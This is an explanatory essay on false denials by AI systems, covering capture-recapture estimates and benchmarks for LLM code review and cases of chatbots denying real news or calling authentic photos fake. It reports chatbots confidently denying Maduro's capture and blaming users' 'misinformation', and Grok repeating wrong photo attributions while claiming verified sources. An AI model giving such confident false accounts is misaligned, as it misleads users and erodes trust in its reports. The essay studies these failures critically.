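Researchers can make the test more realistic by putting real mistakes back. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Briand and colleagues restored 15 to 29 defects to each of four requirements documents before professionals inspected them. They did this to test another method, capture-recapture, against a known number of defects.

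Capture-recapture needs only two reviewers who work separately, with no planted bugs. The method comes from wildlife biology, and a 2015 column from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, explains it with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches some frogs, marks and releases them, then catches a second batch and counts how many are marked.

Suppose that one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer is just as good at finding the rest, their 15 flaws are half of all the flaws, so there are 30:

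Estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws each reviewer found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. The formula fails if the reviewers found no flaws in common, because *m* is then zero. Chapman's version for small numbers adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 29.5 here.

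According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, engineers have applied capture-recapture to software inspections since 1992. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001) explains that the estimated number of defects can help them decide whether to repeat an inspection.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a flaw the first one missed as a flaw the first one found. If the program in the example has 30 more flaws that neither reviewer can recognise, the counts of 20, 15 and 10 don't change, so the estimate is still 30 although the true total is 60. In the extreme case, two copies of the same model might find the same 20 flaws, which would make the estimate 20 and suggest that none remain. Reviewers with different specialities cause overestimates. If the reviewers who found 20 and 15 flaws had only 2 in common,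 the estimate would rise to 150.

### Models that miss the same flaws

Similar models can break the assumption badly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 real code changes that had each introduced a security flaw into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. They asked eight models to review every change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol found 148 of the flaws and its successor, GPT-6 sol, found 202, with 144 in common. Someone who did not know the true total would calculate:

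202 × 148 / 144 ≈ 208

The two models had found 206 different flaws, so the estimate suggests that about two remained. In fact 59 did.

These models come from the same company and used the same software tools, but using models from several companies does not solve the problem. All eight together missed 23 flaws, compared with about 0.05 expected if their errors had been independent. Some flaws are hard for every model, and adding the four weaker models to the four best found only one more flaw. Cloudflare, an internet security company, also warns that a single model tends to look at code "through the exact same lens".

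Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists, can fail without any sign in the estimate. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to count AI agents' actions that were missing from logs. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system, raised that to 269. For code, this suggests comparing a model's findings with those of a fuzzer, a program that feeds random inputs to the code and records crashes, rather than with another model's.

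Repeated reviews have the same weakness. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude models both wrote and audited the instructions for a system of AI agents. The paper acknowledges that a ninth audit with no findings shows only that the instructions are consistent as judged by Claude models.

Agreement among models can be just as misleading when they report a flaw. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, including some assigned to challenge the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL that a single practical test disproved.

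### Missed flaws and false alarms

Most functions in a program are safe, so even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a detector's users. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset, therefore scores a detector by the share of vulnerable functions it misses while flagging at most 0.5% of the safe ones. In a project with 100,000 safe functions, that limit allows 500 false alarms. A detector that always answers "yes" exceeds the limit, while one that always answers "no" stays within it but gets the worst possible score because it misses every vulnerable function.

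The measure suits detectors with an adjustable threshold, but a chatbot that answers in sentences does not have one. Liu and Gao counted both kinds of error on PrimeVul functions, using the flawed and repaired versions of each. Without any outside analysis, DeepSeek's deepseek-flash, reasoning step by step, recognised 78% of the flawed versions but cleared only 36% of the repaired ones. Another DeepSeek model, deepseek-chat, recognised 45% of the flawed versions and cleared about 73% of the repaired ones, an estimate based on how many functions it flagged overall.

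These models score 14% and about 18% on sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the measure applied to Finley's tornado forecasts. If 5% of functions were flawed, a "safe" verdict from either model would be right 96 to 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a system that cleared every function without reading it. One model affirms too often and the other denies too often, but neither distinguishes the two versions well. However, the models were given each function in isolation, and many flaws depend on code elsewhere.

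Yang and colleagues gave their models the whole project. They counted a flaw as found only if the model explained its cause. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models under test, judged whether it had, and another model agreed with 97% of its verdicts. The table shows the results for the 265 flawed changes.

| | Found the flaw | Reported only other problems | Reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
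| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 49 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 66 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 63 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 76 | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 76 | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 126 | 53 |

The last column, which may include a few failed runs, comes closest to a plain "no vulnerabilities found" and accounts for only 22% of the misses. More often, the model raised a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. A programmer who investigated might still find the real flaw, but would have no reason to look after an empty report.

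A tool built for security reviews can make empty reports more common. When GPT-5.6 sol ran inside OpenAI's Codex Security, it found 126 flaws, down from 148, and returned 72 empty reports, up from 41. Yang and colleagues call an empty report an abstention, but a programmer would probably take it to mean that the code is safe. Anthropic's equivalent tool instead raised Claude Opus 5.5's sensitivity by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the cost and with more findings to check.

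Sensitivity also depended on the type of flaw. On average, the models found nearly three-quarters of memory-handling errors but only about half of logic errors. An empty report is therefore better evidence that code has no memory-handling errors than that it has no logic errors.

The same models reviewed repaired versions of the changes, and none of their reports counted as finding the repaired flaw. They may still have raised false alarms, because they often reported other problems and nobody checked whether those were real.

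In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured missed flaws on another set of 265 known flaws, and false warnings on 24 current projects or parts of projects, where the number of flaws was unknown. CodeQL, which searches code with fixed rules, is included for comparison.

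| | Known flaws found | Warnings on current projects | Share of warnings false, C/C++ | Share of warnings false, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 62% | 44 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 72% | 131 | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 6,874 | 86% | 77% |

Claude Code missed fewer of the known flaws, but about four in five of its warnings on current projects were false. Codex's 44 warnings included 35 real flaws, while Claude Code's 131 included only 28. Codex also did most of the labelling, including for its own warnings, but people checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94% of them. The last two columns give the share of warnings that were wrong, not the share of sound code that the tools flagged. No one knows how many flaws the tools missed in the current projects.

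Li and colleagues traced many misses to an incomplete search. In one case, Codex and Claude Code searched a file of more than 17,000 lines for functions that reserve memory. Neither recognised the project-specific function nlmsg_new as one of these, so both missed the program's failure to release the memory it had reserved. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, Codex's sensitivity to this kind of flaw rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. If the tools had reported which functions they checked, a developer could have spotted the gap.

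A more specialised tool, KNighter, gave no warnings about any of the 110 known flaws in C and C++ code. If nobody had known about those flaws, the lack of warnings would have made the code look safe.

Models also tend to stop listing flaws too early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 91% of flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 55% in files with three and 39% in files with nine. Almost everything it reported was correct. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this early stopping "count bias" in *MultiVulnBench* and point out that benchmarks that classify single functions cannot reveal it. A programmer who fixed every flaw on such an incomplete list and then declared the file safe would make a false denial.

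The kind of error also depends on the type of test. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that eight models raised many false alarms when reading source code but found few of the flaws when testing web applications from the outside without a set method.

Most of these studies can count only flaws that somebody has already found. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) counts every warning that does not match a known flaw as a false alarm. Some of those warnings may be right, so it calls its count of false alarms an upper bound. It calls its measured sensitivity a lower bound because a person had to confirm each match, but that bound applies only to known flaws. Flaws that everyone has missed are probably harder to find, so a model's sensitivity to them may well be lower.

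False alarms attract more complaints than missed flaws, because somebody has to deal with each false alarm, while a missed flaw takes up nobody's time until someone discovers or exploits it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% with several leading models. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

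### Scoring by working attacks

Many benchmarks avoid false alarms by accepting only a working demonstration of a flaw. For each of 1,507 past flaws, CyberGym gives a model the code and a description of the flaw and asks for an input that crashes the program. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains, a crash counts only if the same input does not crash the repaired version. A model therefore cannot score by inventing a flaw.

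A model cannot score by correctly clearing sound code on a benchmark where every task contains a flaw. Yang and colleagues list six such benchmarks, including CyberGym. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, mainly rewarded teams for triggering and repairing planted flaws, and gave no points for correctly reporting that a program was sound.

Such tests measure a kind of sensitivity but not specificity. A model gets zero whether it wrongly calls the code safe, reports an imaginary flaw or gives up. Developers who train models to do well on these tests have reason to make them search harder, but not to make them better at recognising when code has no flaws.

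Even a correct denial can count as a failure. In ExploitGym, a model has to use each of 898 known flaws to run code of its choice on the target system. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow this. For the other 270 to 360 or so, a model that correctly said the flaw cannot be used to run code would score zero, the same as a model that tried and failed.

A high score also shows skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Epoch AI assessed Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws, because Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the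 best models apart.

The indirect evidence included a rise in the number of serious flaws made public across 21 organisations, which in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for searches for such flaws, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, which developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that the earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could find. That is plausible, but curl may still have flaws that all the tools miss.

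Skill at exploitation helps a model avoid false alarms. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised relatively few because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. The same check can cause false denials if a model dismisses every flaw it fails to exploit.

Recognising a flaw in a short extract does not show that a model could have found it in a whole program. Fort showed small models the relevant code, and several recognised flaws that Mythos had found. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities* compared isolating the code to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. *Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, a company that sells code-checking tools, reports that no model reliably identified a flaw Mythos had found, even when given the function that contained it, unless it also had a precise description of how the flaw worked.

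### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification can justify an absence claim without relying on a search. An engineer states a property in mathematical terms, such as "this function never writes outside its 64-byte buffer". The engineer also describes mathematically what each instruction does, then proves that the property holds for every input. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

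Suppose the function copies *n* bytes into the buffer only after checking that *n* is at most 64. It fills positions 0 to *n* − 1, and *n* − 1 is at most 63, so it never writes past the last position. This short argument covers every permitted value of *n*.

The proof covers only the property it states. It does not rule out reading too much data from somewhere else, which is how the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 exposed passwords and other secrets on servers that used OpenSSL. An engineer would have to state and prove separately that the code never makes such reads. No list of properties is certain to rule out everything an attacker might exploit.

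A proof can also rest on a wrong description of the program. The argument above depends on *n* never being negative. If the programmer stored it as a number that can be negative, −1 would pass the check. C's standard copying function would then treat −1 as a very large positive number and write far beyond the buffer. The proof would still be valid, but for a slightly different program. The computer-checked proof of the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, was completed in 2009 and also depended on the assumption that the hardware worked as described.

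Within these limits, verification tools distinguish denials from abstentions. An automatic verifier may prove a property, produce an input that violates it, or run out of time. A model reviewing code could report in the same way, and say "no input can do this" only when it has a proof.

Proofs could also help with training, because a program can check a proof but can't check an unsupported claim that code has no flaw. The developer would have to choose the property in advance, since a model that chose its own could earn the reward by proving something trivial. The answer would also have to state the property and its assumptions, because "if *n* is not negative, this function never writes outside its buffer" is a much narrower claim than "this code is safe".

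## What deployed chatbots have denied, and how readers respond

Chatbots often answer questions about the news with little more than a statement that something did or did not happen, whereas an engineer who claims that a program has no flaw can attach a proof or at least state which parts the search covered. On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT and Perplexity, a chatbot that advertises answers from the live web, both replied that it had not happened.

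### The capture of Maduro

Both chatbots also explained why the user might believe otherwise. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes ChatGPT as blaming the "confusion" on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity called the premise of the question "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and suggested that any sensational claims came from misinformation. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

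The Tow Center for Digital Journalism warns in the Columbia Journalism Review that such replies could persuade people that someone has manipulated them. It nevertheless calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because the answer dates its information to late 2025. That seems too generous, since the answer gives that date only for its statement that Maduro was still president and gives no date for its denial that an invasion had led to his capture.

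Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not have mentioned the raid. The Tow Center disagreed. When it put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault was in how ChatGPT decides when to search.

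Chatbots do not search for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. An automatic router decides when to search, and the companies do not disclose exactly how. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use fewer resources on the answer. The Tow Center argues that a chatbot is defective if its company advertises live search and it fails to search for a simple question about the news. Telling users to remember the cutoff makes them responsible for the router's decision, which they can't see.

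Marcus suspects another explanation for the improvement, which is that OpenAI patched this particular problem by hand. ChatGPT already answered correctly a couple of hours after Wired's test. The Tow Center's test therefore shows that ChatGPT could find the answer by 5 January, but not why it failed on 3 January. Any patch may have been incomplete, since a blogger published a long dispute with ChatGPT about Maduro in April, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026).

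Wired and the Tow Center could both be right. The cutoff explains why the model had no report of the raid, and the router explains why it did not look for one. Neither explains why ChatGPT denied the raid instead of abstaining, since the lack of reports was not evidence that the raid hadn't happened. It could have said that it had no information after September 2024, as the Llama model that Slocum and colleagues tested often did when asked about recent events.

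A chatbot that believed whatever users told it about the raid would have made other errors, such as accepting fake photos as real. The capture did happen, but many pictures of it were fake. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) reports that a watermark detector traced some of them to Google's image tools.

### Authentic pictures called misattributed or fake

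On the social network X, users can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and ask it whether a post is true. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined two of its answers about photographs from Gaza. The first photograph showed a girl begging for food. An Associated Press photographer took it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025, but Grok said it showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in August 2014. The second, in a post by the American senator Bernie Sanders, showed a mother with her malnourished child. Grok said it was from Yemen in 2016, but the agency's records date it to 23 July 2025 in Gaza.

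Each answer is a false denial if the question is whether the photograph shows what the post says. It is also a false affirmation, because Grok attributed the photograph to another place and year. Readers mostly responded to the denial. Many repeated Grok's answers to dismiss the pictures as misinformation, and some cited them to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes a similar case from August 2025. Grok said an authentic photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza showed a Yemeni child in 2018. People publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation by sharing the photograph. When users challenged the answer, Grok said it relied on verified sources, and it gave the same wrong answer the next day.

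In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a real video showed fire running along drainage channels beside a road in Tehran. Grok attributed it to a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users sent footage of that wildfire for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer. Grok's reply ended, "Real events yes, this video no." It accepted that the strikes on Tehran had happened but still denied that the video showed their effects.

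Grok also attributed footage of a bombed girls' school in Minab, Iran, to a 2021 attack in Kabul. When it gave this answer, some people on X were claiming that the strike on the school had never occurred. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, cites this as a case in which misinformation on X appeared to shape Grok's answers. If it did, some users' denials led to a denial by Grok, which other users could then cite as independent confirmation. The similarity between Grok's answer and the users' claims is not enough to prove that the claims influenced it.

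Grok made both kinds of error about a single fire in Glasgow. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that a post on X presented a real video of the fire as footage of Tel Aviv, and Grok agreed. When another user asked about a real photograph of the same fire, Grok repeatedly said it was AI-generated. A general tendency to believe or disbelieve posts therefore cannot explain both answers.

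### Full Fact's trial

Other evidence points mainly towards false affirmations. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began putting the claims it was investigating to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. Its reporters worded each question neutrally, asked it shortly before publishing their own article, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, some of them shared by several models. Sorting Full Fact's list by the main mistake in each entry gives:

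| Main mistake | Entries |
|---|---|
| Called a fake, edited or staged picture or video real | 19 |
| Gave real footage the wrong place, date or event, or stated something else untrue | 16 |
| Denied something real | 4 |

Three models accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israel's missile defences. Two of the four denials came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which said both before and after Full Fact's article that real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. When asked again about a claim involving Zohran Mamdani, Grok corrected its first error but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

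The 19 to 4 split doesn't show that these models affirm more readily than they deny, because Full Fact mostly investigates claims that turn out to be false. If a picture is fake, a model asked whether it is real can make a false affirmation but not a false denial. The pictures from Gaza and Tehran were authentic, so only a denial could be wrong in those cases. To compare the two errors, Full Fact would have to ask about similar numbers of real and fake pictures.

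The companies raised other objections. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used its programming interface, not the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google retested after Full Fact had published its articles, which some models cited when they corrected themselves, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier.

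### From incidents to rates

Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors cannot be turned into an error rate. The individual cases are even less useful for estimating how often errors occur. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% sample of requests on X for Grok to check a post, limited to those using one of a few set phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, which implies about 479,000 in all, or 8,000 a day. At that volume, a dozen published mistakes are compatible with almost any error rate.

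Published cases are also unrepresentative. Journalists write about denials they can recognise as false, usually because there is plenty of other evidence. Wired could tell that ChatGPT was wrong about Maduro because news organisations had already reported his capture. If ChatGPT wrongly tells a patient that two drugs do not interact, the patient may never find out, so the error may go unreported.

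Wack and Warren's data allow a rough estimate of both error rates. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. The researchers had a second chatbot, Perplexity's search model, judge a smaller sample. Where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Applied to 1,000 verdicts, those figures give:

| | Perplexity: accurate | Perplexity: inaccurate |
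|---|---|---|
| Grok: true | 433 | 81 |
| Grok: false | 98 | 388 |

By this standard, Grok rejected 98 of 531 accurate posts, or about 18%, and accepted 81 of 469 inaccurate ones, or about 17%. But Perplexity is a weak reference standard, as its answer about Maduro shows, and the two systems may make the same mistakes, which would not show up in this comparison. Human judgment is also a difficult standard to use, because fact-checkers often disagree. In a study by Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, professional fact-checkers agreed with one another on only 59.3% of such posts, while Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9%.

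*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of search in a more controlled way. For two weeks in February 2026, the researchers gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reports in six languages. With search on, the chatbots answered an average of 88.1% of the 2,100 questions correctly. When the researchers switched search off for the questions about the United States and Canada, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from about one to about twelve a day, out of 25 questions.

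This supports the Tow Center's emphasis on search, but it does not measure false denials. The questions assumed the event was happening and asked for a detail, such as the city hosting peace talks, so a chatbot that knew nothing about the talks would guess a city rather than deny that there were any. Chatbots were also less accurate when answering freely than when choosing from a list, at about 71% against 87% on one day's questions, so ordinary users probably see more errors than the main results suggest.

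The researchers then tested for the opposite mistake, accepting a false claim, by inserting a false detail into 100 questions. One question attributed a figure about the White House's policies to the Heritage Foundation, although the article had attributed it to another organisation. Gemini 3 Pro missed 20% of the false details and GPT-5 missed 64%. OpenAI's systems denied a real event in January and accepted most of the invented details in February. Training a chatbot to trust the user's account of the news more would reduce false denials but lead it to accept more false details.

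### Claims from before and after the cutoff

Researchers can also test how models handle news they have not seen by dividing the claims in a fact-checking benchmark by date. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025, which came after the models' cutoffs. The models could answer true, false or unknown, and could not search.

The table shows an F1 score and a correlation for each model. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for true claims and for false claims. The correlation between the model's verdicts and the right answers is 1 if they always match and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

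| | F1, before → after | Correlation, before → after | "Unknown", before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% → 49% | 0.41 → −0.02 | 8% → 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% → 45% | 0.36 → −0.07 | 8% → 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.09 | 8% → 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% → 64% | 0.47 → 0.29 | 6% → 9% |

GPT-4o abstained far more often on the later claims, but it still gave a verdict on 71% of them. Abstaining more was sensible, since the verdicts it did give were no better than guesses.

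Allowing GPT-4o to search raised its F1 on the whole benchmark from 65% to 84%. To save money, however, the researchers repeated only the questions it had got wrong. This missed any right answers that search would have made wrong, so the improvement is probably exaggerated.

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found the opposite pattern with 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.6% on claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% on later ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy also rose, from 66.1% to 79.8%. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so its accuracy covers only the claims it judged.

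Saju and colleagues suggest several explanations. OpenAI may have trained the models further on later data, and a claim published after the cutoff may concern an earlier event. The models may also judge claims by style, such as how formal or detailed they are, without any information about whether they are true.

The two studies also use different scores, which could explain much of the conflict. Suppose 80% of a set of recent claims are false, and a model calls every claim false. Its accuracy is 80%, though it does no better than guessing at telling true claims from false ones. Its F1 is 89% for the false claims and zero for the true ones, which averages 44%. GPT-4o's results on recent claims are close to these figures, with 80.5% accuracy in one study and an F1 of 49% in the other.

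A model that tends to call unfamiliar news false could therefore appear to improve after its cutoff in one study and get much worse in the other. Neither study shows that GPT-4o did this. Publishing separate error rates for true and false claims would show whether it did. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones with search would do much better on the same claims.

### How false denials affect belief

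*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to a chatbot's verdicts. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers assigned people to see no fact-check, a fact-check by ChatGPT, a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check, or a fact-check written by people.

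The ChatGPT of early 2023 was much readier to deny than to affirm:

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The model never called a false headline true, but when it gave a verdict on a true one, it was wrong more often than right. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so the model may have known less about them.

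Testing such a fact-checker on equal numbers of true and false headlines makes its "false" verdicts look more reliable than they would be if most headlines were true. If 900 of 1,000 headlines were true, a model with the same error rates would correctly reject 90 false headlines but also call 180 true ones false, so two-thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

Among participants who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts, belief in the four true headlines it called false was 12.75 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval about 7 to 19) than among people who saw no fact-check. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9.12 points higher (about 2 to 16). The first effect is unsurprising, since people who trust a fact-checker will sometimes believe its mistakes. The second complicates the case for having chatbots abstain when they are unsure. ChatGPT often expressed uncertainty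 by saying that something was possible but that it had no information, and some readers may have taken this as mild support.

The experiment found no significant change in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly rejected. Overall, its fact-checks did not significantly change discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. The estimated change was a fall of 4.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 10 to a rise of about 1. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

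The comparison with human fact-checkers is not entirely fair. The human fact-checks opened with a plain verdict, were always right and described the publisher's reputation. The researchers also tested them a year later, on different people. A model that gave equally clear and correct verdicts might do as well.

When ChatGPT had correctly rejected a false headline, people who chose to see its verdict were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who chose not to. The verdicts didn't necessarily cause this difference, because people may have chosen to check mainly the headlines they already believed.

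The findings about wrong and uncertain verdicts rest on only six headlines. The model is obsolete, but that matters less here because the experiment studies how people respond to a false denial. A more important limitation is that ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment can measure how much a false denial misleads readers but not whether a false affirmation would mislead them more.

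### Trusting an alarm and trusting silence

Engineers studied a similar problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system, compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (carrying on without checking when it is silent). False alarms mislead people who comply, while people who rely on the system are misled when it misses a danger.

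*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether false alarms weaken only compliance and misses weaken only reliance. Students performed a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a second system. Misses appeared to weaken only reliance, but false alarms weakened both and harmed the students' overall performance more than misses did.

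False alarms may do this extra damage because people notice them. Someone who responds to an alarm and finds nothing wrong learns that the aid was mistaken, and may trust it less in general. Misses may never be discovered, because people who rely on the aid don't check when there is no alarm. This would fit the fact that prescribers override most alerts from drug-interaction software. It also suggests that user complaints are a poor guide to which error is more common.

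A chatbot's "no" can lead a person to stop looking, as a warning light that stays off does. People may trust the "no" more, because it explicitly answers their question. A student who watches an aid for an hour can also learn how often it fails, whereas someone who asks a chatbot one question about two drugs has no such chance. The result for false alarms may therefore not apply to chatbots.

But readers do treat silence as information. Wack and Warren cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people think the headlines without warnings were more accurate. People apparently made the closed-world assumption described earlier, taking the lack of a fact-checker's warning to mean that a headline had passed a check, although nobody had checked it.

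Warnings can make people too trusting of information that carries no warning, but other research cited by Wack and Warren found the opposite side effect. In experiments by Hoes and colleagues, fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible.

### Is a false denial harder to notice?

When a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two drugs don't interact, the error is harder to catch than an invented court case, which a lawyer can look up. The patient would have to repeat the search for interactions, and someone with the time and skill to do that might not have asked the chatbot.

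Grok's denials about photographs, by contrast, could be checked. They gave a place and a date, and a reverse image search was enough for DW to trace the picture of the girl in Gaza to the Associated Press. Many users still repeated Grok's answer. People may not check an error even when they can, and a specific detail such as "near Sinjar mountain" may make a denial more convincing.

Readers may also be less inclined to check a denial because it matches what they suspect. Someone who asks "Is this true?" often has doubts already, and Grok rated about half of the doubted posts as true. A meta-analysis that Wack and Warren cite found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. If a chatbot rejects a true report, it confirms the reader's mistaken doubt.

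Public corrections are less likely to help in such cases. X users can add context to posts through Community Notes, but X displays only notes that mark a post as potentially misleading. The 2,981 notes that contributors had written confirming posts in Wack and Warren's data therefore cannot appear. Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. Verdicts of true or mostly true make up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on Snopes. Community Notes contributors can instead attach a note to the chatbot's wrong reply, as they did with Grok's answer about Tehran, but someone must first notice that the reply is wrong.

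A false denial is probably easiest to catch when it concerns the news. ChatGPT's statement about Maduro, for example, contradicted front-page stories. People who already know a subject may notice false denials and false affirmations equally well, much as the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. The disadvantage would then fall on people without that knowledge, who are also the most likely to ask.

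None of these experiments was a direct test, which would show people false denials and false affirmations about comparable facts, in equally confident wording, and count how many of each they questioned or looked up.

Chatbots could give readers more to check. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. A link does not help much with a bare denial, because most things that never happened have no page saying so. It would help more if the chatbot gave the date of its newest source. A reader who saw "I found no report of this, but my information ends in September 2024" on 3 January would have known to look elsewhere.
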